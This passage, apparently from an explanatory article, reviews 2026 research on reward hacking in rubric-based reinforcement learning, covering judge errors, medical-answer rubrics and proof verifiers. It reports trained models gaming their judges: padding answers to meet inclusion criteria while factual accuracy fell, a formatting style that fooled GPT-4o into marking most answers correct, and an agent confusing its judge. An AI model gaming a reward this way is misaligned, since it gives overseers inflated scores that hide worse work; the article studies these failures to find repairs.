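The reverse is true on easy problems. If all eight attempts are valid and the grader wrongly rejects one, that attempt gets −2.65. This may be why random false negatives did more damage than random false positives in a school-level mathematics experiment that Arunkumar and colleagues cite. MiniMax removed overly easy problems from its training set, so its priority suits the problems that remained.

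*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the same system, reports that M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, both above the human gold-medal threshold. These scores don't show how much any layer of the verifier contributed, because MiniMax also trained M3 to find and repair errors and had it search through many candidate proofs for each problem.

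### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

The clearest evidence on separate criteria comes from medical and scientific questions rather than proofs. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubrics written for each question. A judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion in one call, and the reward was the weighted sum of those verdicts. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the verdicts but did not affect training.

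Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The last two columns show the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training, medicine / science (percent) | New credits rejected, medicine (percent) | New credits rejected, science (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
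| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 / 75.8 | Rose from 39 to 65 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 / 92.1 | 15 to 21, no upward trend | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10 percent of the medical criteria. The share of its new credits that the panel rejected rose from 39 percent to about two-thirds by the end of training. The rise is more informative than the starting figure, which is high partly because changes in a noisy judge's verdicts also count as new credits. The rise was about as large when the researchers trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

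Training with the weak judge also hurt scores on HealthBench. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Under a marking scheme for √2 + √3, for example, a judge might give full credit for "states and proves that √6 is irrational" when the proof only states it. It might credit a missing step because the step is easy to infer. Or it might accept the irrationality of √2 when the item is about √6. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. MiniMax tries to prevent the second kind by having its verifiers distinguish what a proof contains from what they inferred themselves, and it says this brought some of the largest gains in its search for proofs.

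### Completeness rose while accuracy fell

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward the wrong thing if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model trained by the strong judge. With the rubric, the three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of the questions. Without it, they preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

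| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics gave 90.2 percent of the weight to criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6 percent to criteria for avoiding errors and other unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, much as M2's proofs had grown.

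Length alone may explain some of the decline in factual correctness. The judges' instructions tied that rating to the number of false claims, so a longer answer with the same proportion of errors would score lower. As answers met more of the criteria for including content, the number of false claims tended to rise, but the proportion of claims that were false did not.

One false step can invalidate a proof, and even at a constant error rate, a proof with more claims is more likely to contain a false one. If each claim has an independent 2 percent chance of being false, all the claims will be true 67 percent of the time in a proof with 20 claims, but only 33 percent of the time in a proof with 55.

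Another limitation of the comparison is that the "rubric-free" judges also used separate criteria. Before giving an overall score, they rated five general qualities that were not written for the specific question. Their instructions also said that an answer with many items, several of them wrong, should score below a shorter accurate one. This is sensible, but it makes the judges more likely to prefer the original model's shorter answers.

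The pattern was weaker on HealthBench questions. Completeness rose by 0.84 points, factual correctness fell by 0.42, and overall quality fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once and describe the link with the rubrics' content as correlational.

A marking scheme for a proof also mainly lists things to include, but its items can require a valid derivation, whereas many of the medical criteria only require the answer to make a particular statement. How far the result applies to proofs probably depends on how strictly the judge checks that the derivations are valid.

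### Is a single overall score safer?

An overall score doesn't give a model a list of items to cover, but it can fail just as badly. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a training run on factual questions in which GPT-4o judged the answers. Around step 400, the share of answers it marked correct on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5 to 95 percent, but only 6.7 percent of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had found a style of formatting that misled the judge. This happened in only one configuration, with Qwen3-4B, and the other models and reward mixes looked normal.

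Similarly, when Tan and colleagues rewarded only an overall grade for mathematical reasoning, accuracy collapsed while the average grade approached its maximum.

In principle, specific criteria should make style less effective at raising the score, because style has to influence several judgments instead of one. But they also let a proof gain points by appearing to satisfy each criterion. M2's longer proofs may have benefited from both their style and the appearance of meeting the criteria.

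These experiments show that both kinds of score can be exploited, but they can't show which is easier to exploit. None of them trained the same model once with a judge's overall score and once with the same judge's scores on separate criteria, then compared how much each reward overstated the quality of the results. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers a training environment that could help with this comparison. The researchers planted known biases in its judge, so they can observe when a model begins to exploit them.

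### Which repair fits which weakness?

A stronger judge helps when the weak one gives credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, switching to the strong judge also reduced the loss of overall quality, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Some loss remained because even a perfect judge can't penalise errors that the rubric doesn't cover.

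Explicit error criteria address that gap. In one small example from *Gaia2* (2026), a study of AI agents, an agent learned during training to produce outputs that confused the judge. Adding a general style check stopped this, but the researchers added it after they had seen the exploit, and nobody can list every future exploit in advance.

An error criterion also needs enough weight and a judge that can apply it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, items that required the judge to check whether claims were true had only 3.6 percent of the weight. The share of these items that the answers met rose slightly, from 36.2 to 39.1 percent, while separate ratings of factual correctness fell. The researchers suggest adding more criteria that target errors, but they didn't test this. For proofs, a veto would give such a criterion more influence than a small weight would.

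Other papers change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for the model to tailor its answers to a fixed list, but it can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.

An independent overall judge can catch faults that no criterion covers. Mahmoud and colleagues used such a judge only to evaluate the results, and it revealed a decline that did not show up in the rubric scores. MiniMax included judges without a rubric in the reward, which can prevent such a decline, but its results don't isolate the effect of those judges. Once a judge supplies part of the reward, the model can learn to exploit it, so researchers need at least one other judge that is not used in training.

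Stopping training early can limit the damage from a weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap can be calculated without an outside judge, and it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training judge's score kept rising, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Because the gap is based on answers written to satisfy the rubric, it can't measure what the rubric leaves out.

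A better judge of proofs also has to identify the right error. When MiniMax trained M3 to judge proofs, 70 percent of the reward depended on naming the same errors as the reference judgment, and 30 percent on the verdict. M3 therefore couldn't earn most of the reward by guessing from a proof's appearance. DeepSeek's verifier, by contrast, lost no reward for the quality of its analysis when it missed an error. But MiniMax's reference judgments came from the layered verifier, so M3 may have learned to miss the errors that verifier missed.

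Adding judges doesn't help when they all miss the same error. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. A panel of model-based verifiers had checked all six proofs. Official graders gave four of them full marks and the other two a total of 2 points. The paper attributes an error in the system's own scoring to a blind spot that model-based verifiers appear to share.
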